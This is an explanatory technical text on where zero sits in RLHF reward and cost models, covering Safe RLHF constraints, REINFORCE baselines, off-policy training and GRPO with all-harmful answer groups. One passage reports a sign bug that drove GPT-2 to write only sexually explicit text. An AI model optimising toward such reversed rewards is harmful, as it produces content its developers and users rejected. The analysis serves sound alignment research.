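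*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a set of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. Judges rated each pair of answers from -3 to 3 or chose "Neither response is valid". A negative rating means only that the first answer was better. Wang and colleagues removed every pair for which even one judge had chosen "neither". This keeps poor comparisons out of the training data, but it also removes judgments that could have helped train a reward model to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

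Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use the rejections instead. They treat "none of these" as an extra option, which economists call an outside option, and fix its score at 0. The probability that a judge picks answer i from a list is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(j)}}$$

where the 1 stands for the outside option, since e⁰ = 1. It follows that R(i) is the logarithm of P(i) divided by the probability of rejecting everything. Suppose judges choose answer A 20% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and reject both 70% of the time. A's score is log(0.2/0.7) = -1.25 and B's is -1.95. The gap between A and B is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the constant is no longer free. If we add 2 to both scores, the predicted rate of rejection falls from 70% to 24%, which the judges' votes contradict.

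A negative score now means that judges would usually rather reject the answer than accept it. This is useful for a program that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, because even that answer may be unacceptable. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers such a program returned more than doubled as the batch grew from 1 to 32. A version that could decline to answer when no answer passed a calibrated threshold reduced these failures by 70%.

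The zero depends on the sample of votes as well as on the judges. Rho and Lee warn against discarding half the rejections to balance the data, as a developer might do if rejections are much more common than choices of any one answer. This adds log 2, or about 0.69, to every answer's score, so an answer that should get -0.5 gets about +0.19. Discarding all the rejections, as Wang and colleagues did, leaves nothing to determine where zero falls.

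Judges' standards can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes between models that did not change during the study. They assume that a voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below the voter's threshold. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose among people who kept voting, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023.

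The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People still preferred the same answers but accepted fewer of them. An answer just above zero on a scale from 2023 could therefore be below zero on one from 2024, even though its text and rank were the same. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models from the same month and correcting for it.

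Even a stable threshold of this kind would not separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Someone who wants to poison a dog may find a complete recipe acceptable and reject a refusal. Developers have to ask judges whether answers are harmful if they want zero to mark the line between harmful and harmless.

### A cost model with zero at the boundary of harm

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless, and an answer counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the labels trained a separate cost model, in which a higher number means a more harmful answer and a positive number is bad.

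For a pair in which A is the more harmful answer, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(A) - C(B)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_A\, C(A)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_B\, C(B)\big)$$

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and -1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss and doesn't depend on the zero. The other two do, because they are low only if harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. Suppose A and B are both harmful and have costs of 4 and 2. The loss is 0.27. Subtracting 5 from both costs leaves the first term alone but raises the total to 4.49, since both answers are now on the wrong side.

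Dai and colleagues also interpret the labels as comparisons. They imagine an answer exactly on the boundary between harmful and harmless, with a cost of 0. Labeling an answer harmful then means judging it more harmful than this imaginary one, which serves the same purpose as Rho and Lee's outside option.

The sign of the cost model's output agreed with the human label for 95.62% of test answers in the first of three rounds, and for 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two. The later rounds included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, which may have made classification harder. The human labels are also uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with one another about safety only 66.53% of the time.

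Dai and colleagues then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its costs low. Ideally every answer would have a cost of at most 0, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

Here R is the score for helpfulness, 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts and answers, and d is a safety margin. Training approximates this by maximising R - λC with a changing weight λ. The weight rises when the average cost is above -d, which makes harmlessness count for more, and falls when the average cost is below -d.

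Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, according to human labels. After three rounds of training, it gave harmful answers to 2.45%, and human judges also found its answers more helpful. Harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used only a harmful-or-harmless classifier as the cost. They conclude that the method needs both the comparisons and the labels, because the comparisons provide the direction in which to change the model and the labels help to set λ.

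### What moving the line changes

Adding a constant to every cost can change which policies the constraint allows. Suppose a frank policy has an average helpfulness of 5 and a cautious one has 3, and the limit on the average cost is 0.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Average cost | Average cost after adding 2 | Allowed before | Allowed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 5 | -1 | 1 | yes | no |
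| Cautious | 3 | -4 | -2 | yes | yes |

Before the shift, both policies are allowed and the frank one is chosen, but afterwards only the cautious one is allowed. Moving the limit from 0 to -2 without changing the costs would have had the same effect. Dai and colleagues similarly lowered the limit from 0 in the first round to -3 in the other two.

Adding a constant to every cost matters here because of the constraint. Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight and no constraint. With a weight of 1, the frank policy scores 5 + 1 = 6 and the cautious one 3 + 4 = 7. Adding 2 to every cost lowers these scores to 4 and 5, so the cautious policy is still ahead by 1.

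The constraint applies to the average cost, so a negative average doesn't mean that every answer is harmless. A model that gives harmless answers with a cost of -5 nine times out of ten, and very harmful ones with a cost of 10 the rest of the time, has an average cost of -3.5, which meets even the stricter limit of -3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the line between harmful and harmless at a cost of 0 but requires the constraint to hold with high probability.

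Suppose the model only ever produces the four poisoning answers, and all four are over the line, with costs of 10, 9, 8 and 7. No policy can then meet an average-cost limit of 0, because the average is at least 7. The cost term -λC is still highest for the vague hint, so it favours the hint over the other three answers even though the hint is also harmful.

The response with the higher cost may also be more helpful. If the complete recipe scores 6 for helpfulness and the hint scores 1, then R - λC is -4 for the recipe and -6 for the hint when λ = 1, so the recipe ranks higher. When λ = 2, the values are -14 and -13, so the hint ranks higher. The two are equal at λ = 5/3, where the recipe's 5 extra points of helpfulness offset its 3 extra points of cost. Since the average cost is over the limit, λ keeps rising until it passes this value.

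Subtracting 20 from every cost leaves the differences between the answers the same, so the preferred answer still changes at λ = 5/3. But all four costs are now negative, so λ falls, and the model learns to give the complete recipe. The position of zero therefore affects how much weight training gives to harm, even though the order of the costs, and so which answer counts as less harmful, stays the same.

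Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Dai and colleagues' cost model puts zero in the wrong place. When the model compares two harmless answers, it has to give one a higher cost, and they say that enough comparisons can push that cost above zero. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels. This count doesn't match the loss above, which includes both answers' labels with every comparison. For five harmless answers, costs of -1, -2, -3, -4 and -5 would satisfy all ten comparisons and all five labels, so nothing forces a harmless answer's cost above zero.

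Their examples are more convincing than the count because they show a trained cost model making such mistakes. One prompt asked how to get sensitive information from government databases. The answer was a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", but it still received a cost of 0.70, apparently because of the words it used. Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier only on harmful and harmless labels. Its costs lie between 0 and 1, and the same refusal gets 0.35, which counts as safe. Because this cost is never negative, its sign doesn't indicate whether an answer is safe, and the threshold between safe and unsafe is somewhere above zero.

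Pandit and colleagues also changed the penalty to apply only while the average cost is over the limit. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. This result conflicts with Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier alone works poorly, but Pandit and colleagues changed the training data, the cost model and the penalty together, so we can't credit the improvement to the labels alone.

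### A reversed sign

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally negated a reward while training a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People compared the continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model learned to write continuations that the reward model scored higher. A penalty for differing too much from the original model kept the text natural.

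A code cleanup introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to produce the lowest-rated content while still writing natural language. Because the instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when continuing innocent passages.

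Making every reward negative would not have had that effect. Suppose a cheerful continuation has a reward of 2, a dull one has a reward of 0, and an explicit one has a reward of -4.

| Change | Cheerful | Dull | Explicit | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | -4 | cheerful |
| Subtract 10 | -8 | -10 | -14 | cheerful |
| Multiply by -1 | -2 | 0 | 4 | explicit |

The subtraction preserves the ranking and the multiplication reverses it, as with the engineer's utilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that should win 95% of comparisons would win 5% after the multiplication.

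The average score of the original model's text would not have revealed the bug, because the researchers had set it to 0 and reversing every sign leaves it at 0. The people rating the continuations could see what was wrong but could not stop the run, and the researchers were asleep until it finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest copying the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory halt the production line.

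## A policy-gradient update when every reward is negative

Suppose every answer a language model can give has a negative reward. A common training rule then makes an answer less likely each time the model samples it, even if it is the best one available. Averaged over many samples, though, the rule still favours the best answer, because the average update depends on the differences between rewards, not on their signs. This holds when the model trains on answers it has just generated, but it can fail if the answers come from an older version of the model.

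### The REINFORCE update

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly to raise the expected reward. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model samples an answer y, receives a reward r(y), and changes its parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives the answer y, and α is the learning rate, a positive number that scales the step. The gradient ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction and makes y more likely. A negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged.

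The effect is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. An answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. When the model samples y, the logit of y changes by

$$\alpha\, r(y)\,\big(1-\pi(y)\big)$$

and the logit of every other answer v changes by -α r(y) π(v). These changes add up to zero, so whatever the sampled answer loses, the others gain.

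### Why a baseline doesn't change the average

Most versions of REINFORCE subtract a baseline b from the reward. This adds the term -b ∇ log π(y) to each update. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard proof that this term averages to zero. Since ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π,

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

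The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change of parameters can make every answer more likely. The extra term therefore averages to -b times zero, which is zero. Adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using a baseline of -c, so it doesn't change the expected update either.

The proof requires a baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. If b always equaled that answer's reward, every update would be zero.

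Developers often sample a group of G answers to one prompt and use the group's mean reward as the baseline. This bends the requirement, because each answer's reward is part of its own baseline. The damage is small, as we can see by separating the answer's own reward from the rest. If b_i is the mean reward of the other G - 1 answers, then

$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \left(1-\frac1G\right)(r_i - b_i)$$

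The baseline b_i doesn't depend on answer i, so it leaves the expected update unchanged. Using the full mean therefore just multiplies the expected update by 1 - 1/G, which is 3/4 for a group of four and 7/8 for a group of eight. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this. With a group of one, the factor is zero because the only answer is compared with itself.

Subtracting the group mean also ensures that adding a constant to every reward leaves each update unchanged, because the constant cancels. With a fixed baseline, adding a constant leaves the update unchanged only on average.

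### Three answers with rewards of -10, -9 and -8

Suppose a model gives three answers with equal probability, their rewards are -10, -9 and -8, and the learning rate is 1. The table shows how the logit of the best answer, whose reward is -8, changes after each possible sample.

| Sampled answer | No baseline | Baseline of -9 |
|---|---|---|
| -10 | +3.33 | +0.33 |
| -9 | +3.00 | 0 |
| -8 | -5.33 | +0.67 |
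| Average | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Without a baseline, sampling the best answer lowers its logit by 8 × 2/3 = 5.33. With a baseline of -9, its advantage is +1, so sampling it raises its logit by 2/3. But the average change in its logit is +1/3 in both columns. Without the baseline, sampling the other two answers more than offsets the decrease, because each raises the best answer's logit by a third of its own penalty, and their penalties are larger.

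In general, the average change in an answer's logit is

$$\alpha\,\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is now the policy's expected reward. The expected reward here is -9, so on average the -10 answer loses 1/3 and the -9 answer stays where it is. With rewards of 90, 91 and 92, the three averages would be the same.

When the baseline is the expected reward, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes positive advantages as better than expected and negative ones as worse. Like the zero in Jeffrey's theory, this zero moves as the expected reward changes. Once the model has learned to give the best answer nine times out of ten and the middle one otherwise, its expected reward is -8.1, and the middle answer's advantage has fallen from 0 to -0.9.

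### What single updates do to a learner

A real learner takes a limited number of steps, each based on a sample instead of the average. In the table, the changes have a standard deviation of about 4.0 without a baseline and 0.27 with one. A learner without the baseline would therefore need roughly 217 times as many samples to estimate the average equally well. The extra variation comes from the rewards' distance from zero, not their sign. Adding 100 to every reward makes them all positive but moves them further from zero, which raises the standard deviation to 43.

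Large steps cause a further problem, because equal average changes in the logits don't guarantee equal average changes in the probabilities. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, sampling the best answer cuts its probability from 33% to 0.02%, while sampling either of the others raises it to 50%, so the average stays at 33%. With the baseline, the best answer's probability becomes 58%, 42% or 33%, depending on which answer is sampled, and the average is 44%. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average is 33.44% with or without the baseline, so the two updates agree only when the steps are small.

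*Zero Collapse* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the learning rate in a task where the return drops to zero beyond a threshold. Without a baseline, an answer with zero return produces no update, so the learner can't learn from crossing the threshold. A positive baseline gives that answer a negative advantage. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the baseline markedly reduced sudden drops in reward, but at 0.0001 it didn't prevent failed runs.

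Positive rewards can also make a learner commit to an answer too early. If we add 11 to the three rewards, they become 1, 2 and 3, and each update makes the sampled answer more likely. If the learner samples the worst answer first, that answer's probability rises from 33% to 58%, so the learner is likely to sample it again and raise its probability further.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this feedback in bandit tasks, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and gets a reward at once. They used natural policy gradient, a relative of REINFORCE that makes larger updates for options the policy rarely chooses. One task had two options with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of -1, which is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. They ran it 100 times at each of three learning rates. After 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% of the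 runs had settled on the worse option, from the lowest learning rate to the highest. Any constant baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because choosing either option then raises the probability of the better one.

Variance alone can't explain such failures. In a task with three options and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline that minimises variance, then raised or lowered it by 1/2. Both shifts produce the same variance, and each was tested in 15 runs. Policies with the lowered baseline quickly settled on a single option, sometimes the wrong one. Every run with the raised baseline reached the best option, although learning could be slower. Some runs went wrong even with the minimum-variance baseline.

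A high baseline makes more advantages negative, so updates more often make the learner less likely to repeat the option it just chose. This protects it from getting stuck, but can also make it less likely to choose the right option. For the task with two options, Chung and colleagues proved that when the baseline is so high that both advantages are always negative, the learner's preference for the better option eventually exceeds any given level. They did not prove that it stays above that level.

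*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports the view that a baseline does more than reduce variance. With natural policy gradient, subtracting the policy's expected reward lets the learner converge to the best policy, even though the variance is unbounded with or without the subtraction. The paper attributes the convergence to less aggressive updates.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) analyses a bandit learner that always finds the best option eventually, even without a baseline. If its baseline is its exact expected reward, every sample after some point makes the best option more likely. Without a baseline, samples that lower the best option's probability keep occurring forever if at least one other option has a positive reward. If all rewards are negative, the samples that lower this probability are those of the best option itself.

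Chance in the first sampled update can decide the outcome of a whole run. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) trained policies on a task in which damage accumulates over a long period. Eight runs settled on maximum effort in the starting state within the first 10,000 steps, about 1% of training. Two others avoided this because their first sampled update didn't push the policy towards maximum effort, although the expected update did.

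### Training only on wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn much from negative rewards alone, which push it away from the answers it samples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 maths problems, with each model writing eight answers per problem. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one -1. One version of the training used only the correct answers and another only the wrong ones.

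The table shows the percentage of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts. The second column lists a reward of 0 for answers left out of training, because the effect is the same. GRPO is a widely used method that normalizes the rewards within each group.

| Training | Reward if correct / wrong | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
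|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 1 / 0 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 0 / -1 | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Correct answers at one-tenth weight | 0.1 / -1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 1 / -1, then normalized | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training only on wrong answers raised the success rate on a single MATH attempt from 63.2% to 75.7%, almost as much as GRPO did. It also preserved the variety that lets a model succeed within 256 attempts, while training only on correct answers reduced it. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less reliable because that exam has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

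The first two training methods should have the same expected update, because their rewards, 1 and 0 in one case and 0 and -1 in the other, differ only by a shift of 1. Zhu and colleagues' objectives confirm this, since one maximises the total probability of correct answers, the other minimises the total probability of wrong answers, and the two probabilities add up to 1. The large gap in results must therefore come from something the expected update leaves out. It may arise because single updates differ from the expected one, or from practical details, since the program made several updates from each batch and the two versions trained on different numbers of answers.

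Zhu and colleagues explain the gap by analysing single updates token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 60%, the right one 30% and a nonsensical one 10%. If it samples the wrong token, a reward of -1 with a learning rate of 1 lowers that token's logit by 0.4, and raises the right token's by 0.3 and the nonsensical one's by 0.1. The probabilities become 44%, 44% and 12%. Most of the lost probability goes to the right token because it was already more likely than the nonsensical one. By contrast, a reward of +1 for a correct token lowers the logit of every alternative, including other tokens that would also have led to a correct answer.

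This mechanism relies on the model having good alternatives. The update lowers the probability of the sampled answer without specifying a better one, so the probability shifts to answers that were already likely. If the likely alternatives to a harmful answer are also harmful, their probability increases the most.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which were already strong at maths. Performance declined when they trained the models on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps, but adding the correct answers back at one-tenth of the weight prevented the decline. They also had to switch off normalization, because when only wrong answers are left, every reward is -1 and so is the mean, and subtracting the mean would make every advantage zero.

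The kind of wrong answer also seems to matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that near misses provide a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. It proposes training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### When the answers come from an older policy

Generating answers is slow, so developers often reuse answers from an older version of the model. This is called off-policy training, and it breaks the proof about baselines. The gradients averaged to zero because the model sampled each answer with its current probability π(y). If an older policy samples it with probability μ(y), the average gradient for that answer's logit is μ(y) - π(y), which is zero only if the two policies agree. Adding a constant c to every reward therefore adds

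$$\alpha\, c\,\big(\mu(y) - \pi(y)\big)$$

to the average change. A positive constant pulls the model back towards the older policy, and a negative one pushes it further away. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, prove a general version of this result.

The constant can even determine the model's final policy. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula for that policy when the model keeps training on answers from one fixed older policy. The table shows the formula's results for our three answers, assuming the older policy gave them equal probability.

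| Rewards after the shift | Average reward of the older policy | Final probabilities, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 91, 92 | 91 | 33.0%, 33.3%, 33.7% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 16.7%, 33.3%, 50% |
| -0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0%, 16.7%, 83.3% |
| -1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| -10, -9, -8 | -9 | almost always 100% for one answer, which depends on the start |

With large positive rewards, the model mostly copies the older policy. As the average reward falls towards zero, the model concentrates on better answers. Below zero, the update mainly pushes the model away from the older policy, widening any difference already between them. For example, the older policy might sample three answers equally often, while the current model gives the worst a probability of 60%, the middle one 30% and the best 10%. Rewards of -10, -9 and -8 would then raise the worst answer's logit by 2.07 on average and lower the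 best answer's by 1.77, so the model would move towards the worst answer.

Le Roux and colleagues explain why negative rewards are dangerous when a model trains on stored answers. A stored answer keeps coming back however unlikely it has become, and each update lowers its log-probability further, which can continue without limit and eventually ruin the model. When a model instead trains on answers it has just generated, an answer that has become unlikely rarely appears in the data again, so the push against it fades.

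In the table, the best compromise seems to be an average just above zero. Arnal and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a bandit task with 100 options, where the older policy earned about 0.54 on average. The final policy still used many options when the baseline was below 0.54, but only one once the baseline reached 0.54. Repeating the process with data from this new policy couldn't recover the lost options.

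They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, with rewards of 1 and -1 and eight answers per prompt. An older copy of the model, updated every 250 steps, generated the answers. For the baseline, they used the group mean plus a small offset. All seven runs with an offset of 0 collapsed, while seven runs with an offset of -0.1 were more stable. An offset of -0.1 adds 0.1 to every advantage. Adding 0.1 to the rewards would have had no effect, because subtracting the group mean would have removed it.

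This advice is the opposite of what one would conclude from Chung and colleagues' bandit results, where a low baseline was the risky choice. There, the model learns from its own choices, so making a sampled answer more likely also makes the model sample it more often, and a mistake can reinforce itself. Here, the samples come from an older policy, whose choices don't depend on what the model has just learned, and a low baseline keeps the model's choices nearly as varied as the older policy's.

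Lowering the baseline by β adds β ∇ log π(y) to the update for every sampled answer, good or bad. This is the same update used to train a model to imitate those answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes Arnal and colleagues' method as REINFORCE plus imitation of an older model. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), Cao, Yuan and Xie interpret the lower baseline as pessimism, meaning caution about answers that the data barely cover.

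In principle, developers can restore the invariance by multiplying each update by π(y)/μ(y), which gives each answer the weight it would have had if the current model had sampled it. But this factor is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become enormous for long answers, and developers usually cap it. Han and Hu point out that capping it breaks the invariance.

For example, suppose the older policy gave our three answers equal probability and the current one gives them 10%, 30% and 60%, from worst to best. The correct weights are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8, and a cap of 1 reduces the last one to 1. The average update still raises the best answer's logit by 0.19 when the rewards are -1, 0 and 1, but lowers it by 10.5 when they are 99, 100 and 101.

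Subtracting the group mean removes the constant here too, but another bias remains if the developers cap each token's ratio separately. Han and Hu correct it by also subtracting from each token's weighted gradient its average under the policy that generated the answers. That policy can differ from the one being trained even without old data, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

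Le Roux and colleagues propose a rule that depends on the sign of the reward. Answers with positive rewards get full weight, as in imitation. Answers with negative rewards get a weight of π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1, so the update suppresses an answer less as the model becomes less likely to give it. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B kept improving with this rule as it moved away from the policy that had generated its data, while plain REINFORCE made it much worse. Under this rule, shifting a reward from just below zero to just above it also changes how the method weights that answer.

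## GRPO when every sampled answer is harmful

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, trains a language model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. Many developers now use it to train models to reason. If all the answers are harmful, GRPO makes the less harmful ones more likely and the more harmful ones less likely, whatever the signs of their rewards. Some critics want to judge answers against a fixed threshold instead, so that an update never reinforces a failed answer. A threshold changes individual updates, but its effect on average is much smaller than one might expect.

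### From rewards to advantages

GRPO samples G answers to a prompt, scores them, and gives each one the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ (the baseline) is the group's mean reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by s gives the advantages in every group the same typical size. The table applies the formula to the four answers about poisoning a dog.

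| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| -10, -9, -8, -7 | -8.5 | 1.12 | -1.34, -0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| The same plus 100 | 91.5 | 1.12 | -1.34, -0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| The same divided by 10 | -0.85 | 0.11 | -1.34, -0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| -10, -9, -8, 0 | -6.75 | 3.96 | -0.82, -0.57, -0.32, +1.70 |

In the first three rows, GRPO makes the vague hint (-7) and the better of the two sketchy answers (-8) more likely. In the last row, a refusal with a reward of 0 replaces the hint. The -8 answer and its reward are unchanged, but its advantage drops from +0.45 to -0.32, so GRPO makes it less likely.

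Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, rewrite the advantage so that it contains only differences between rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{\frac1G\sum_j (r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_j\sum_k (r_j-r_k)^2}}$$

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any reward's difference from the group mean. Multiplying every reward by a positive number scales that difference and the group's standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. The advantages therefore keep exactly the information that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale carries.

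The advantage then enters the objective that training maximises:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big]$$

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. If the answer's advantage is positive, the objective rises with ρ until ρ reaches 1 + ε, and clipping keeps it flat beyond that. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as ρ falls, until ρ reaches 1 - ε. The last term, D, penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets the penalty's weight. Neither the clipping nor the penalty depends on where zero is on the reward scale.

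Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Four answers with rewards of -7.03, -7.02, -7.01 and -7.00 get the same advantages as the original four. If the scorer is a reward model, gaps that small may be noise, but GRPO still makes full-sized updates from them.

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that some of this insensitivity to scale would remain without GRPO's division. Developers usually apply updates with AdamW, which adjusts its steps to the typical size of recent gradients. Multiplying every reward in a training run by 10 therefore makes almost no difference if there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. GRPO's division acts on each group separately, so it also changes how much one prompt counts relative to another.

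They also warn developers not to monitor training by the value of the objective. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so before the first update on a batch, when every ρ is 1, the reward part of the objective is zero for every group, whether it contains four poisoning recipes or four polite refusals. To find out whether the answers are harmful, a developer has to look at the rewards or the answers themselves.

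### Where relative training ends up

Vojnovic and Yun also ask which policies GRPO would leave unchanged if training ran to the end, ignoring the clipping. They compare these with the result of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The best policy for that objective is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

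where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every term by the same factor, which Z cancels, so the zero has no effect here either. The scale does. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives our four answers equal probability, the final probabilities are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%, from worst to best. Dividing the rewards by 10 flattens them to 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. With GRPO, both sets of rewards lead to the same policy.

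In a group of two, GRPO always gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse one -1, however far apart their rewards are, so only the order of the rewards matters. In very large groups, GRPO's objective approaches the expected reward divided by the reward's standard deviation.

Suppose the model can only give the complete recipe or the vague hint, and GRPO compares two answers at a time. If p is the final probability of the hint and p_ref is its probability under the reference policy, Vojnovic and Yun's condition for a stable policy becomes

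$$p\left(1-\frac{1-p}{\beta}\right)=p_{\text{ref}}$$

The right side can't be negative, so p must be at least 1 - β. A popular software library used a default β of 0.04 at the time, which makes the probability of the hint at least 96%. This holds even if the reference model gave the hint only once in a thousand answers. Relative training can therefore move nearly all the probability to the less harmful of two harmful answers, and it stops there because the model produces no better answer.

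### Groups with equal rewards

If the scorer gives only 1 for a harmless answer or 0 for a harmful one, all four poisoning answers get 0. The mean and standard deviation are then also 0, so the advantage is 0/0. By convention this counts as 0, so the group produces no update apart from the penalty. Four harmless answers would have the same result. The effect of a uniformly harmful group therefore depends on how finely the scorer grades harm, since graded scores give the hint a strong push.

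Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that such groups are common in safety training. They trained several reasoning models on harmful prompts with a yes-or-no safety reward, and in half of the groups all eight answers were unsafe. If the model gives a safe answer with probability p, the chance that a group of G contains both kinds is

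$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

When p, the chance that an answer is harmless, is 50%, nearly every group of eight contains both harmful and harmless answers. The share of such groups falls to 7.7% when p is 1% and to 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns less from prompts it nearly always answers harmfully than from prompts where its answers vary.

Some developers add a bonus for variety to keep the model exploring. Chen and colleagues point out that when every answer in a group is unsafe and gets the same reward, only this bonus and the penalty for leaving the reference model still act on the policy. If every answer the model is likely to sample is unsafe, the two together spread probability across the unsafe answers more evenly than the reference model does. For example, with equal weights they turn an 80:20 split between two unsafe answers into 67:33. In Chen and colleagues'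 experiments on difficult prompts, unsafe answers stayed frequent during training and became more varied.

Researchers disagree about what to do with groups that have equal rewards. The DAPO method discards them, whether the answers are all correct or all wrong. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, argue that ignoring all-wrong groups is the main reason GRPO works better than plain REINFORCE. They trained two models on maths problems, with four answers per problem and rewards of 1 and -1. REINFORCE without a baseline lowers the probability of all four answers in an all-wrong group, while GRPO ignores them. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests.

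| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Correct answers only (RAFT++) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE without all-wrong or all-correct groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

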